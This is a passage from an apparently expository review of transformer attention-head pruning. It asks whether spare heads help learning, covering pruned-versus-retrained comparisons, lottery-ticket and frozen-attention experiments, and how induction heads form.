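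For every batch, each gate takes a fresh random value from what is called a Hard Concrete distribution. One can picture this as drawing a number between 0 and 1, with a learned parameter $\phi_i$ that controls which end is more likely, and then stretching the range so that it runs from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1. Anything below 0 becomes exactly 0, and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1. A gate therefore has a real probability of being fully closed, and this probability changes smoothly with $\phi_i$, so gradient descent can adjust it. The training objective is

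$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's ordinary weights, $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the usual translation loss, and the sum is the expected number of open gates. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. In practice nearly every gate ended up either almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, so the closed heads could simply go and the gates with them.

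This training began from a converged model, so it combined pruning with recovery training. The surviving heads adapted, and when few remained, some that had attended to the neighbouring word also began to track grammatical relations. In one experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates only on the encoder's heads and froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads. Ten of the 48 encoder heads were enough to keep the WMT model within 0.15 BLEU of its full score, and four were enough to keep the subtitles model within 0.25.

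These cuts are much deeper than Michel and colleagues managed. Recovery training is a likely reason, although the models and the ways of choosing heads also differ.

### The comparison with models trained from scratch

For the main comparison, Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention. For each pruned model, they then trained a new model from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer. The full models scored 29.6 on WMT and 32.4 on the subtitles.

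| Data | Heads left (encoder / decoder / cross) | Pruned from the full model | Trained from scratch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 75 (14 / 31 / 30) | 29.62 | 29.47 | 0.15 |
| WMT | 58 (12 / 21 / 25) | 29.36 | 28.95 | 0.41 |
| WMT | 36 (8 / 13 / 15) | 29.06 | 28.56 | 0.50 |
| WMT | 26 (5 / 9 / 12) | 28.90 | 28.41 | 0.49 |
| Subtitles | 104 (27 / 31 / 46) | 32.24 | 32.23 | 0.01 |
| Subtitles | 61 (13 / 17 / 31) | 32.23 | 31.98 | 0.25 |
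| Subtitles | 28 (6 / 9 / 13) | 32.27 | 31.84 | 0.43 |

The pruned model and the model trained from scratch have the same architecture, so the total drop in BLEU can be split into two parts. On WMT, a model trained from scratch with 26 heads scores 1.19 BLEU below the full model. Removing 118 heads from the trained full model accounts for 0.70 of that, and training without those heads accounts for the other 0.49. Pruning the full model to 75 heads causes no measurable drop, so any benefit from the other 69 heads was limited to training.

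Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model is trained with only a few heads. The numbers are consistent with this conclusion, but also with other explanations.

Some of the gap may be noise, because each number in the table seems to come from a single run, without error bars. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (Wang and Tu, 2020) treats a drop of 0.5 BLEU as generally significant on standard translation benchmarks, and only one of the seven gaps is that large. All seven are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pruned models for each dataset all come from one converged model. If that model was better than usual by chance, all of them would benefit. But this should help lightly and heavily pruned models about equally, whereas the gap grows as more heads are removed. Preliminary experiments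 by Voita and colleagues also found advantages of 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU for fine-tuning a trained model. The gap is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The unequal training is harder to dismiss. A pruned model gets the full model's entire training and then a further stage with the gates. Voita and colleagues give no step counts for the models trained from scratch, and they list a single learning-rate schedule, with no retuning for the smaller layouts. For a fair comparison, the small models should get extra steps. By a rough count of the weights, a model with 26 heads needs about three quarters of the full model's computation per token, so equal compute would allow about a third more steps, plus some more to match the gate training.

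The models trained from scratch took their layouts from the pruned models. Without training the full model first, nobody would have known to keep 5, 9 and 12 heads of the three kinds. The comparison therefore measures only the value of the inherited weights.

Voita and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same pattern. For example, *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that sparse versions of a transformer and an image classifier trained from scratch could not match their pruned counterparts. But that study removed individual weights scattered through the network, and a head is a much larger unit. In image networks, whether training from scratch can match pruning seems to depend on the size of the units removed.

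### The dispute over retraining pruned networks

The usual way to make a small image classifier is to train a large network, prune it, then fine-tune what is left. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared the result with the same small network trained from random weights. With equal epochs, the small network passes through the data as many times as the large one did. With equal compute, it makes more passes, because each one takes less computation. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they never went beyond twice the number of epochs. The table shows some of their ImageNet accuracies, in per cent.

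| Network and what pruning removed | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch, equal epochs | From scratch, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, some filters | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| VGG-11, half the channels | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| VGG-16, 60% of individual weights | 73.63 | 71.50 | 73.42 |
| ResNet-50, 60% of individual weights | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

After pruning removed whole filters or channels, training the smaller network from random weights usually worked at least as well as keeping the inherited weights. On ImageNet, however, networks pruned by removing individual weights mostly kept an advantage over those trained from scratch.

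Changing only the training budget could reverse a result. In one version of VGG-16 with fewer channels, pruning and fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.23 points relative to the large network. Training from scratch lowered it by 2.75 points with equal epochs but raised it by 0.21 with equal compute. A head resembles a channel more than a single weight, so Voita's gap of half a BLEU point might also disappear with equal compute. This is only an analogy, since none of the networks in the channel experiments has attention heads.

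*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about filters. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned their pruned ImageNet networks for 20 epochs at the lowest learning rate from the original training. When fine-tuned for 90 epochs instead, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 or 0.01 and then decayed, the pruned ResNet-34 beat Liu and colleagues' best from-scratch results. But they had left fine-tuning out of their equal-compute budget because it was short. Ninety epochs is as long as they trained the large network, so the pruned network now had a much larger total budget.

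*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) lists conflicting results on whether fine-tuning works better than training from scratch. In its own experiments, fine-tuning generally did better, most clearly on ImageNet.

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that trains well on its own, provided that it starts from the values it originally had in the large network. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of the original starting values depended on the learning rate. They removed 80% of the weights of a ResNet-50 and trained the rest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original values gave 90.92% accuracy and new random ones gave 89.71%. At 0.1, which was better for both, the figures were 91.83% and 91.69%. Most of the advantage had therefore come from a poor learning rate. The same could be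 true of the gap between Voita's pruned models and those trained from scratch, and we can't rule it out without retuning the learning rate.

Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020), in *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, tested a version of the idea on transformers. They trained a full translation model to find out which weights to keep, removed the others, reset the remaining weights to their original values or their values after a few training steps, and trained again. With up to 85% of the weights removed, the result was about as good as ordinary pruning by weight size. The removed weights were therefore of little use after the first few steps, except for working out which weights to remove. The same may not be true of whole heads.

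### When the dispensable parts appear

If spare heads help only for a while, there should be a point in training after which a model can do without them. Michel and colleagues looked for a related change by pruning a smaller German-to-English model at every epoch. In epochs 1 and 2, the BLEU score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that the heads mattered about equally. From about epoch 10, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and still keep 85–90% of its unpruned score at that epoch.

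That is a loose standard. For a model that scores 30, it allows a loss of 3 to 4.5 points, many times larger than any gap in Voita's table. The early result could also reflect a weakness in the importance score, which is a linear estimate. If the score ranks heads badly in a barely trained model, pruning by score will look like pruning at random even if some heads matter more than others.

Wang and Tu asked the same question about whole sub-layers, the attention and feed-forward parts that make up each layer. Their translation models had 30 sub-layers. They ablated each one at different points in training and could identify most of the important ones by epoch 3 or 4, but not at initialisation. Models trained from three different random seeds showed similar patterns, with decoder self-attention generally the least important and decoder feed-forward parts the most. A sub-layer's importance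 therefore seems to depend more on its place in the architecture than on its starting values.

The number of unimportant sub-layers also depends on the training set-up. It was lower in models trained with less dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and in models trained on more data.

Wang and Tu then tried leaving out the seven least important sub-layers from the start of training. They trained all the models below from scratch with the same settings. Scores are in BLEU.

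| Model | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 27.56 | 40.75 |
| Without the seven sub-layers | 27.60 | 40.40 |
| Shallower decoder with as many parameters | 27.31 | 40.12 |

Removing all seven sub-layers from the finished model clearly harmed it, although removing three or four together did not. For German, though, a model trained without them from the start was as good as the full one. If the seven sub-layers were needed for learning, a model that trained with them and then lost them would score above 27.60, and so do better than the full model. Wang and Tu did not train such a model. For French, with about eight times as much data, leaving the sub-layers out from the start lowered the score by 0.35.

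Training may also have failed to make full use of the seven sub-layers. Wang and Tu reset them to their starting values and trained the whole model for another 20,000 steps. This gave 27.70 for German and 41.03 for French, against 27.53 and 40.63 with the same extra training but no reset. The differences are small, and each may rest on a single run, but they suggest that these sub-layers could have contributed more. Wang and Tu reject deficient training as the cause, because signals passed through important and unimportant sub-layers of the same type about equally well. That shows training could reach those weights, but it may still not have found good values for them.

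None of these checkpoint experiments continued training after the removal, so they cannot show when a part stops helping the others to learn.

### Pruning heads in current language models

Many current language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, use grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values. If 32 heads share eight sets, each group has four heads. Deleting one head then saves less than it would if every head had its own keys and values, because the other three heads in the group still need the shared set.

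*Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) deals with this by splitting the credit for the shared weights. It scores each head from the size of its weights:

$$\text{score}(h) = \alpha_q \, e_q(h) + \alpha_{kv} \, \frac{e_{kv}}{g} .$$

Here $e_q(h)$ is computed from the head's own query and output weights, $e_{kv}$ from the key and value weights of its group, and $g$ is the number of heads in the group. The constants $\alpha_q$ and $\alpha_{kv}$ set the balance between $e_q(h)$ and $e_{kv}$. The shared key and value weights are removed only when every head in the group has been removed. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) instead removes whole groups, including their keys and values, and uses perplexity to choose which ones.

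Other studies look for the heads that are safest to remove. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, remove heads only from the higher layers, then rescale the vectors because removing heads changes their size. Without retraining, this method did better than earlier ones across 27 datasets on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) targets heads that direct their attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, and tests this approach on Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Comparing pruning methods can show which heads a trained model can best do without, but not whether the model needed those heads to learn.

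*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did include models trained from scratch. The team, which included Mingjie Sun and Zhuang Liu from the 2018 study of image networks, trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters, and retrained it on 50 billion more. They then trained the same pruned architectures from random weights, on either the 50 billion retraining tokens or all 250 billion. For every run they chose the learning rate from five candidates. The table gives perplexities on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better.

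| Pruning method and what it removed | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP: 12 of 32 heads per layer, half the feed-forward units | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Sheared LLaMA: part of the residual stream's width, half the feed-forward units | 8.63 | 11.28 | 8.85 |
| Minitron-width: part of the residual stream's width, a third of the feed-forward units | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
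| Minitron-depth: half the layers | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |

FLAP is the only one of these methods that removed heads, and its pruned model had the largest advantage over training from scratch on all 250 billion tokens. It was also ahead in average accuracy over eight benchmarks, at 66.5% against 65.1%. This is not clear support for Voita and colleagues, because FLAP also removed feed-forward units. It is also the only one of the four methods that kept both the full number of layers and the full width of the residual stream, which may have preserved more of what the large model had learned.

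The two models also received different amounts of compute, even though they were trained on the same number of tokens. The pruned model had 8 billion parameters for 200 billion tokens of its training, whereas the model trained from scratch had 4.5 billion throughout. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the model trained from scratch received only about 62% as much and would have needed about 405 billion tokens to match. Xu and colleagues also used one data order and one way of setting the starting weights, so the variation between runs is unknown.

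In Voita's experiments, the advantage of pruned models grew as more heads were removed. When Xu and colleagues removed more layers or more width, however, the advantage over training from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens shrank, and it had nearly vanished when 81% of the parameters were gone. A model with two of its 32 layers left probably keeps little that is useful from its original training, whereas Voita's most heavily pruned models still had all their feed-forward parts.

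Heads may not be the most expendable part of a model like this. For Sheared LLaMA, Xu and colleagues compared ten layouts of about the same size, with between 16 and 32 heads, and the one with the lowest loss straight after pruning kept all 32. The same kind of search for FLAP selected a layout with 20. Isolating the effect of removing heads would require pruning only heads from a current language model, retraining it, and training the same layout from scratch with equal compute. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

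## Why spare attention heads might help learning

Voita and colleagues' pruned translation models scored up to half a BLEU point higher than models trained from scratch with the same number of heads. If that gap is real and extra training doesn't explain it, the pruned heads must have helped the rest of the model learn before they were removed. They may have given the gradient more routes back to earlier layers, given training more starting points from which a useful head could develop, or made training more stable. All three explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for the first two, and the third probably explains something else.

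### Extra routes for the gradient

An attention head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, M x_j , \qquad M = W_O W_V ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $j$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$, which arrives from the layers above. Backpropagation passes it on to $x_j$ by two routes.

The direct route goes through the values. The head averages over $x_j$, so changing $x_j$ changes the output. This route contributes

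$$\sum_i A_{ij} \, M^{\top} g_i .$$

The other route goes through the attention weights, which depend on how well the key made from $x_j$ matches the query made from $x_i$. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for that match before the softmax. Raising it gives position $j$ more weight and every other position less, so the output moves away from its current average and towards $M x_j$. Writing $\bar{x}_i = \sum_k A_{ik} x_k$ for the average input,

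$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij} \, g_i^{\top} M (x_j - \bar{x}_i) .$$

To get from the score to $x_j$, backpropagation multiplies this by $W_K^{\top} W_Q x_i / \sqrt{d}$ and adds up the results over all $i$. (The vector at position $i$ receives a similar term through its query.)

Both routes contain $M$. If $M$ shrinks to a hundredth of its size while the attention weights stay the same, the head adds a hundredth as much to the residual stream and sends back a hundredth as much gradient. The skip connection around the layer still passes the gradient on in full, so removing the head would barely change the gradient that reaches earlier layers.

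If a head is idle at the end of training because its $M$ is tiny, it can therefore have been a useful gradient pathway only earlier, when $M$ was larger. Such a head can sometimes recover. The gradient for $W_O$ contains $W_V$ but not $W_O$, so $W_O$ can still grow if it is the only one near zero. If $W_V$ is also near zero, both gradients are small.

A model can also do without a head whose $M$ is large. This can happen in a few ways, which affect the gradient differently.

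- **Constant output.** Suppose a head always puts nearly all its weight on the first token and adds the same vector everywhere. Mean ablation does no harm. The route through the attention weights is closed, because $x_j - \bar{x}_i$ is near zero for the first token and $A_{ij}$ is near zero for the others. The route through the values is open, but it leads only to the first position, which in a model that predicts text has no information about later tokens.
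- **Cancelled output.** Suppose one head adds a vector $v$ and another adds $-v$. If they have the same attention weights and opposite $M$, the gradients they send back cancel too. If they attend to different positions, each position can still receive a gradient although the outputs sum to zero. Removing both heads together would then cost nothing, even if both had been useful pathways.
- **Duplicated output.** Two identical heads send back twice as much gradient as one, but so would a single head with $M$ doubled. Duplication mostly changes the speed of learning. If a training step changes each head's $W_O$ by some amount, their combined output changes as if one head's $W_O$ had moved by twice that amount. The pair behaves roughly like one head with a higher learning rate, so retuning the learning rate might remove the advantage.

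In the closest experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model with only one second-layer head active throughout. It learned just as well, but more slowly. The other heads may have been useful pathways, or they may merely have worked like a higher learning rate; the result fits both explanations. The experiment also removed each disabled head's output and gradient together, so it can't show which mattered, but a stop-gradient test could separate their effects.

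Some evidence also suggests that more routes are not always better. In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) let each position attend only to the tokens with the highest attention scores and set all other weights to zero. Since $A_{ij}$ appears in both formulas above, this closes both routes from position $i$ to the ignored tokens. Yet these models often learned much faster than models with full attention on eight small tasks, mostly about formal languages, and generalised as well or better. The result held for different numbers of heads and layers and for different learning rates. Fixed patterns, such as attending only to a window of nearby tokens, did not have this benefit.

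Ram and colleagues explain this through the range of the scores. When the scores entering a softmax span a wider range, their bound allows the output to be more sensitive to small changes in the input, which weakens their training guarantees. The highest scores span a narrower range than the full set. These experiments block connections between positions but keep every head, so they don't test the effect of having fewer heads. They do make it hard to argue that spare heads help learning simply because they add pathways.

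### More chances to specialise

Spare heads might also help by giving training more starting points, an idea that comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis. A subnetwork is a "winning ticket" if it can be trained alone from its original starting values and do about as well as the full network in about as many steps.

Spare heads might help learning by giving a layer more chances to develop a useful head. Suppose a layer needs one head of a certain kind, and each head has a 10% chance of starting with values that training can turn into that kind of head. The layer's chance of success is then 10% with one head, 57% with 8, and 81% with 16. Once the useful head has formed, the others can be removed. These numbers are invented, and the argument assumes that the heads' chances are independent and that a head with a bad start never recovers.

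*On the Compression of Natural Language Models* (2021) reports that the lottery ticket hypothesis holds for BERT, because subnetworks made of the largest weights perform nearly as well as the full model when retrained alone. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), one of the main studies, starts from BERT after pre-training, when the weights are no longer random, so its subnetworks have already benefited from being trained inside the full network. The BERT results therefore show that a small part of the model is enough for learning a new task, but they give little evidence about whether the full model was needed for pre-training.

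Experiments that remove whole heads early in training are more relevant. *EarlyBERT* (2021) multiplies each head by a learned coefficient and adds a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero. After a short period of training, it removes the heads with the smallest coefficients in each layer, then trains the smaller model. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) reports that Behnke and Heafield (2020) showed that up to three quarters of a large translation transformer's heads could be removed during early training.

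This result is what we would expect if spare heads only provide extra chances for successful heads to emerge, since they stop being useful once that has happened. But we would also expect it if the spare heads had never been useful. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing these models with models that had the small number of heads from the first training step.

The single-head runs of Singh and colleagues come close to a direct test, because every run used the same starting values and differed only in which second-layer head was active. Every head eventually learned the task alone, but some took longer than others. The fastest was also the strongest head in the full model, so good starting values seem to give a head an advantage. They don't explain everything, though, because the second-strongest head in the full model was the third slowest alone. On this task, having more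 heads made early success more likely, but a single head would have succeeded eventually.

Extra heads may also let a model learn several things at once. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads on a task that requires more than one kind of attention pattern. Accuracy rose smoothly in the models with several heads but in distinct jumps in the model with one head. In a four-head model, two heads specialized in one role and two in another. This difference in how the models learn doesn't necessarily make the final model better.

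### A model that can be solved exactly

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model simple enough for its training to be described mathematically. The input consists of $L$ tokens, each a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal made from $F$ fixed directions, or features, whose strengths vary from input to input. The task is to output that token.

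The model has one layer with $H$ heads. Each head has a single learned vector $k_h$, computes a score $k_h \cdot x_\ell$ for every token $\ell$, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the tokens. The model's output is the plain average of the heads' outputs. It has no value matrices or skip connections.

When $D$ is large, training has two phases. All the heads first move together towards the average signal, if it is not zero, which takes about the same time regardless of $D$. They begin to differ only after a time proportional to $\log D$. They then learn the features in order, starting with the one that varies most. Some heads start in an unhelpful direction and move to a better one late in training. The simple lottery argument does not allow for this because it assumes that a head cannot recover from a bad start.

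After training, about $H - F$ heads can be removed without much loss. The experiment had $H = 8$ heads and $F = 4$ features, so roughly four heads were spare, leaving one per feature. This seems to match real transformers, where many heads are dispensable after training. The question is whether the model needed the spare heads to learn.

Spare heads did not seem to help learning in this case. Sagitova and colleagues also varied the number of heads from the start of training while keeping four features. When the signal was always one of a fixed set of directions, the error reached its theoretical minimum once there were as many heads as directions, and adding more heads did not reduce it further. This result is for a modified softmax that normalises all the heads together. They report that the error with the standard softmax changes similarly with the number of heads but does not reach the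 minimum. When the signal could be any mixture of the features, more heads continued to help a little, but in that case the trained model could use them for prediction.

With the standard softmax, a spare head can even do harm. Its attention weights have to sum to one, so it always adds something to the output, even when it has found nothing. Suppose there are five tokens and one head puts all its weight on the right one. The error, measured as the squared distance from the ideal weights, is zero. Now add a second head that spreads its weight evenly. The average weight on the right token falls to 0.6, each of the others gets 0.1, and the error rises to

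$$(1 - 0.6)^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.20 .$$

Removing the second head would bring it back to zero. In a full transformer, value matrices and later layers could filter out some of this noise. Sagitova and colleagues point out that redundant heads are harmless in another solvable model, one of linear regression. Even in models this simple, then, how much spare heads matter depends on the task and the architecture. Their own model explains why heads can be removed after training, but not why it would help to train with them.

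### Many heads or many layers

*Multi-head or Single-head?* (Liu, Liu and Han, 2021) argues that having many heads per layer makes training more stable. It compares shallow models that have many heads per layer with deep models that have one. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and no head can use the output of another head in the same layer. The deep models stack the same heads in successive layers, so each head can build on the previous one.

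For example, the large version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The rearranged model has 384 layers with one head each. It also has 16 narrower feed-forward parts in place of each original one, so the two models have almost the same number of parameters, 335.1 million and 337.4 million. In the results below, MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD 2.0 tests question answering.

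| Model and test | Many heads per layer | One head per layer |
|---|---|---|
| English-to-German translation (BLEU) | 27.90 (8 heads, 6 + 6 layers) | 28.40 (48 + 48 layers) |
| BERT-base on MNLI (accuracy, %) | 84.4 (12 heads, 12 layers) | 85.2 (144 layers) |
| BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| BERT-large on MNLI (accuracy, %) | 86.3 (16 heads, 24 layers) | 87.7 (384 layers) |
| BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 84.3 | 85.7 |

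The deep models did better on all five measures, but they were much harder to train. With ordinary starting values, the deep translation model and the 384-layer BERT failed to converge. The 144-layer BERT converged, but failed when the scale of its starting values changed. All three trained successfully with Admin, a method that adapts the starting values to the network and leaves the final architecture the same. No other settings had to change. The scores in the right-hand column come from the models trained with Admin. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of having many heads per layer is stable training.

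By the definition used here, this means that many heads per layer are *not* needed for learning, because a model without them ends up better once its starting values suit it. This resembles the chain of twenty weights, where skip connections helped only because the plain chain had started from the wrong values. The deep translation model does pay for its higher score in training time. Each pass through the data took about twice as long, and the shallow model converged in fewer passes. (The paper's introduction has the deep model converging faster, which contradicts its own detailed comparison.)

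I don't think this explains the gap in Voita's experiments, however.

The deep and shallow models have the same total number of heads, and the deep ones are presumably unstable because of their depth. Voita's small models had fewer heads in the same number of layers, and they trained without trouble to within half a BLEU point of the pruned ones. Liu and colleagues trained shallow models with one to eight heads per layer, but they narrowed the feed-forward parts in proportion, so those runs don't isolate the effect of the heads either.

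### Parts that are present but never trained

If spare heads help by passing gradients back or by adding variety, their weights may not need training. Freezing the heads at their random starting weights tests this, because frozen heads still produce an output and pass gradients to earlier layers.

In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) froze the embeddings, the attention parts or the feed-forward parts of several transformers from the start of training. Two of the models translated from Turkish to English, and a third was an English language model.

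| Frozen at random values | Large translation model (BLEU) | Smaller translation model (BLEU) | Language model (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3 | 23.9 | 37.4 |
| Embeddings | 22.6 | 22.3 | 118.4 |
| Attention | 22.3 | 20.5 | 47.5 |
| Feed-forward parts | 23.2 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| Attention and feed-forward parts | 4.4 | 3.9 | 131.7 |

The table shows that the large translation model lost 1.1–2 BLEU points, which the paper's introduction gives as percentages. The loss is about 5 to 8% of the full score of 24.3, which is still small for a model in which a whole class of components learned nothing. The smaller model lost more when its attention was frozen, and the language model did much worse without trained embeddings. Freezing both attention and feed-forward parts ruined translation, so apparently one can make up for the other only if the one that compensates can learn.

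A frozen attention head has fixed matrices, but it applies them to vectors that the rest of the model can change. Training can therefore adjust the embeddings and the other layers until a random head attends to useful positions. The random values still matter. When Bogoychev froze the attention matrices as diagonal ones, which mostly copy their input, the large model's score fell from 22.3 to 19.4.

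Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, separate these two kinds of rigidity. In one model, they freeze the query and key matrices but train everything else, so the attention weights still depend on the text. In another, they replace the attention weights with a fixed random pattern that is the same for every text. They searched for good settings for each model separately. Their retrieval task, like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment, is associative recall. It uses up to 30 key-value pairs.

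| Test | Fully trained | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (log perplexity) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Retrieval (accuracy) | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |

Dong and colleagues describe frozen queries and keys as competitive, but reporting log perplexity makes the gap look smaller than it is. Perplexity rises by about a third on Wikipedia, from about 16 to about 22, and by about 12% on the web text. The retrieval result is more striking, since a head with random queries and keys can evidently learn to look up the right pair if the vectors it receives can change during training. When the attention pattern is fixed and ignores the text, training the rest of the model does not make up for it.

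The fixed-pattern model also gives some support to the idea that more heads mean more chances. Accuracy improved notably with more heads on adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether brackets balance, but the number of heads made no difference on judging the sentiment of reviews. Each head has its own random pattern, which never changes, although its value weights are trained. Dong and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that more heads help by giving the feed-forward parts a greater variety of patterns to select from.

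A model may need a part to be present even if that part doesn't need to be trained. Leaving the part out tests whether the model needs it at all, while freezing it tests whether it needs training. In Bogoychev's large translation model, full-size feed-forward parts frozen at random values gave 23.2 BLEU, the same as trained ones with a quarter of the hidden units. This suggests that much of their value came from having many units, whether or not those units learned.

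None of these experiments removed the frozen parts after training, and the finished models may well have depended on them. The missing experiment for spare heads is to freeze them at random values, train the rest of the model, and then prune them. If the pruned model performed as well as one whose spare heads had trained normally, and both did better than a model that never had spare heads, then the spare heads would have helped simply by being present during training.

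## Induction heads and the growth of in-context learning

Besides serving as spares, some attention heads might help a model learn other abilities. Early in training, language models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. At about the same time, the models get much better at in-context learning, which is using information in the prompt without changing the weights. One hypothesis is that models must develop induction heads before they can develop other in-context abilities, even if those abilities later rely on different heads. If so, a trained model could lose its induction heads and still keep abilities that it couldn't have learned without them.

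The evidence for this hypothesis comes mostly from tracking heads through ordinary training. The most direct test removed most of the incentive to develop induction heads, and its results were largely evidence against the hypothesis.

### How the circuit copies

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. Predicting "Dursley" takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so the vector at "Dursley" records that the preceding token was "Mrs". In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" matches this record, so the head attends to "Dursley" and raises that token's score. A single ordinary layer can't do this, because the vector at "Dursley" initially contains nothing about "Mrs".

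Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). For a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again except the last, the usual prefix-matching score is

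$$\frac{1}{s-1} \sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\; i+1} ,$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention weight from the second occurrence of token $i$ to the token that followed its first occurrence. In the sequence K M P Q K M P, a perfect induction head attends from the second K to the first M, from the second M to the first P, and from the second P to Q. If those three weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. The score covers attention only, so a head with a high score could still lower the probability of the token it attends to.

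In the models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the loss dropped visibly faster then. Their measure of in-context learning is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models of very different sizes, it rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during this window and then stayed there. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such change. After the change, a model predicted later mentions of "The Dursleys" better, but it did worse on the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

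To test whether the link is causal, they made the circuit easier to build. They changed each head's key at position $j$ to a mixture of its own key and the previous one,

$$\sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A head can then match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning that the measure detects.

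Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They also point out that something else, such as learning to combine layers through the residual stream, could cause both induction heads and other in-context abilities to appear.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

In the image-matching transformer of Singh and colleagues, accuracy stays at about 50% for a long time, while the model guesses between the two labels in the prompt, and then rises to nearly 100%. To find the cause of this plateau, they clamped activations during training. At every step, clamping sets some activations to the values they would have if one part of the circuit already worked perfectly, while the other parts train as usual. If the plateau disappears, the delay came from learning the clamped part.

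A simplified version of the paper's toy model, a product of three numbers, shows why a plateau can arise. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 (1 - abc)^2$ and start all three numbers at 0.01. The gradient for $a$ is $-(1 - abc)\,bc$, or about −0.0001. With $c$ clamped at 1 it is about −0.01, and with both $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1 it is about −1. Each number changes slowly until the others have grown, much like the weights in the chain of twenty.

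For the real circuit, they used a model with a single active head in the second layer.

| Clamped parts | Parts that still had to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Nearly all | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
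| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth from the start |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output depend on one another. Based on their data, copying appears to be harder than earlier work had mostly assumed, at least when there are many labels. Adding labels delayed the drop in loss because copying took longer to learn, while adding image classes delayed it because matching took longer.

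Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, used a still simpler setting to test whether the rest of the network helps this circuit to form. Their transformer has two layers with one head each, no feed-forward parts, and $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vector for each item. They prove that if the weights start at zero, training uses the average gradient over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction, then the weights move along only 19 directions. By the end of training, the weights had moved far along only three of these. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the label whose item matches, and the last outputs that label. These three directions correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found by clamping.

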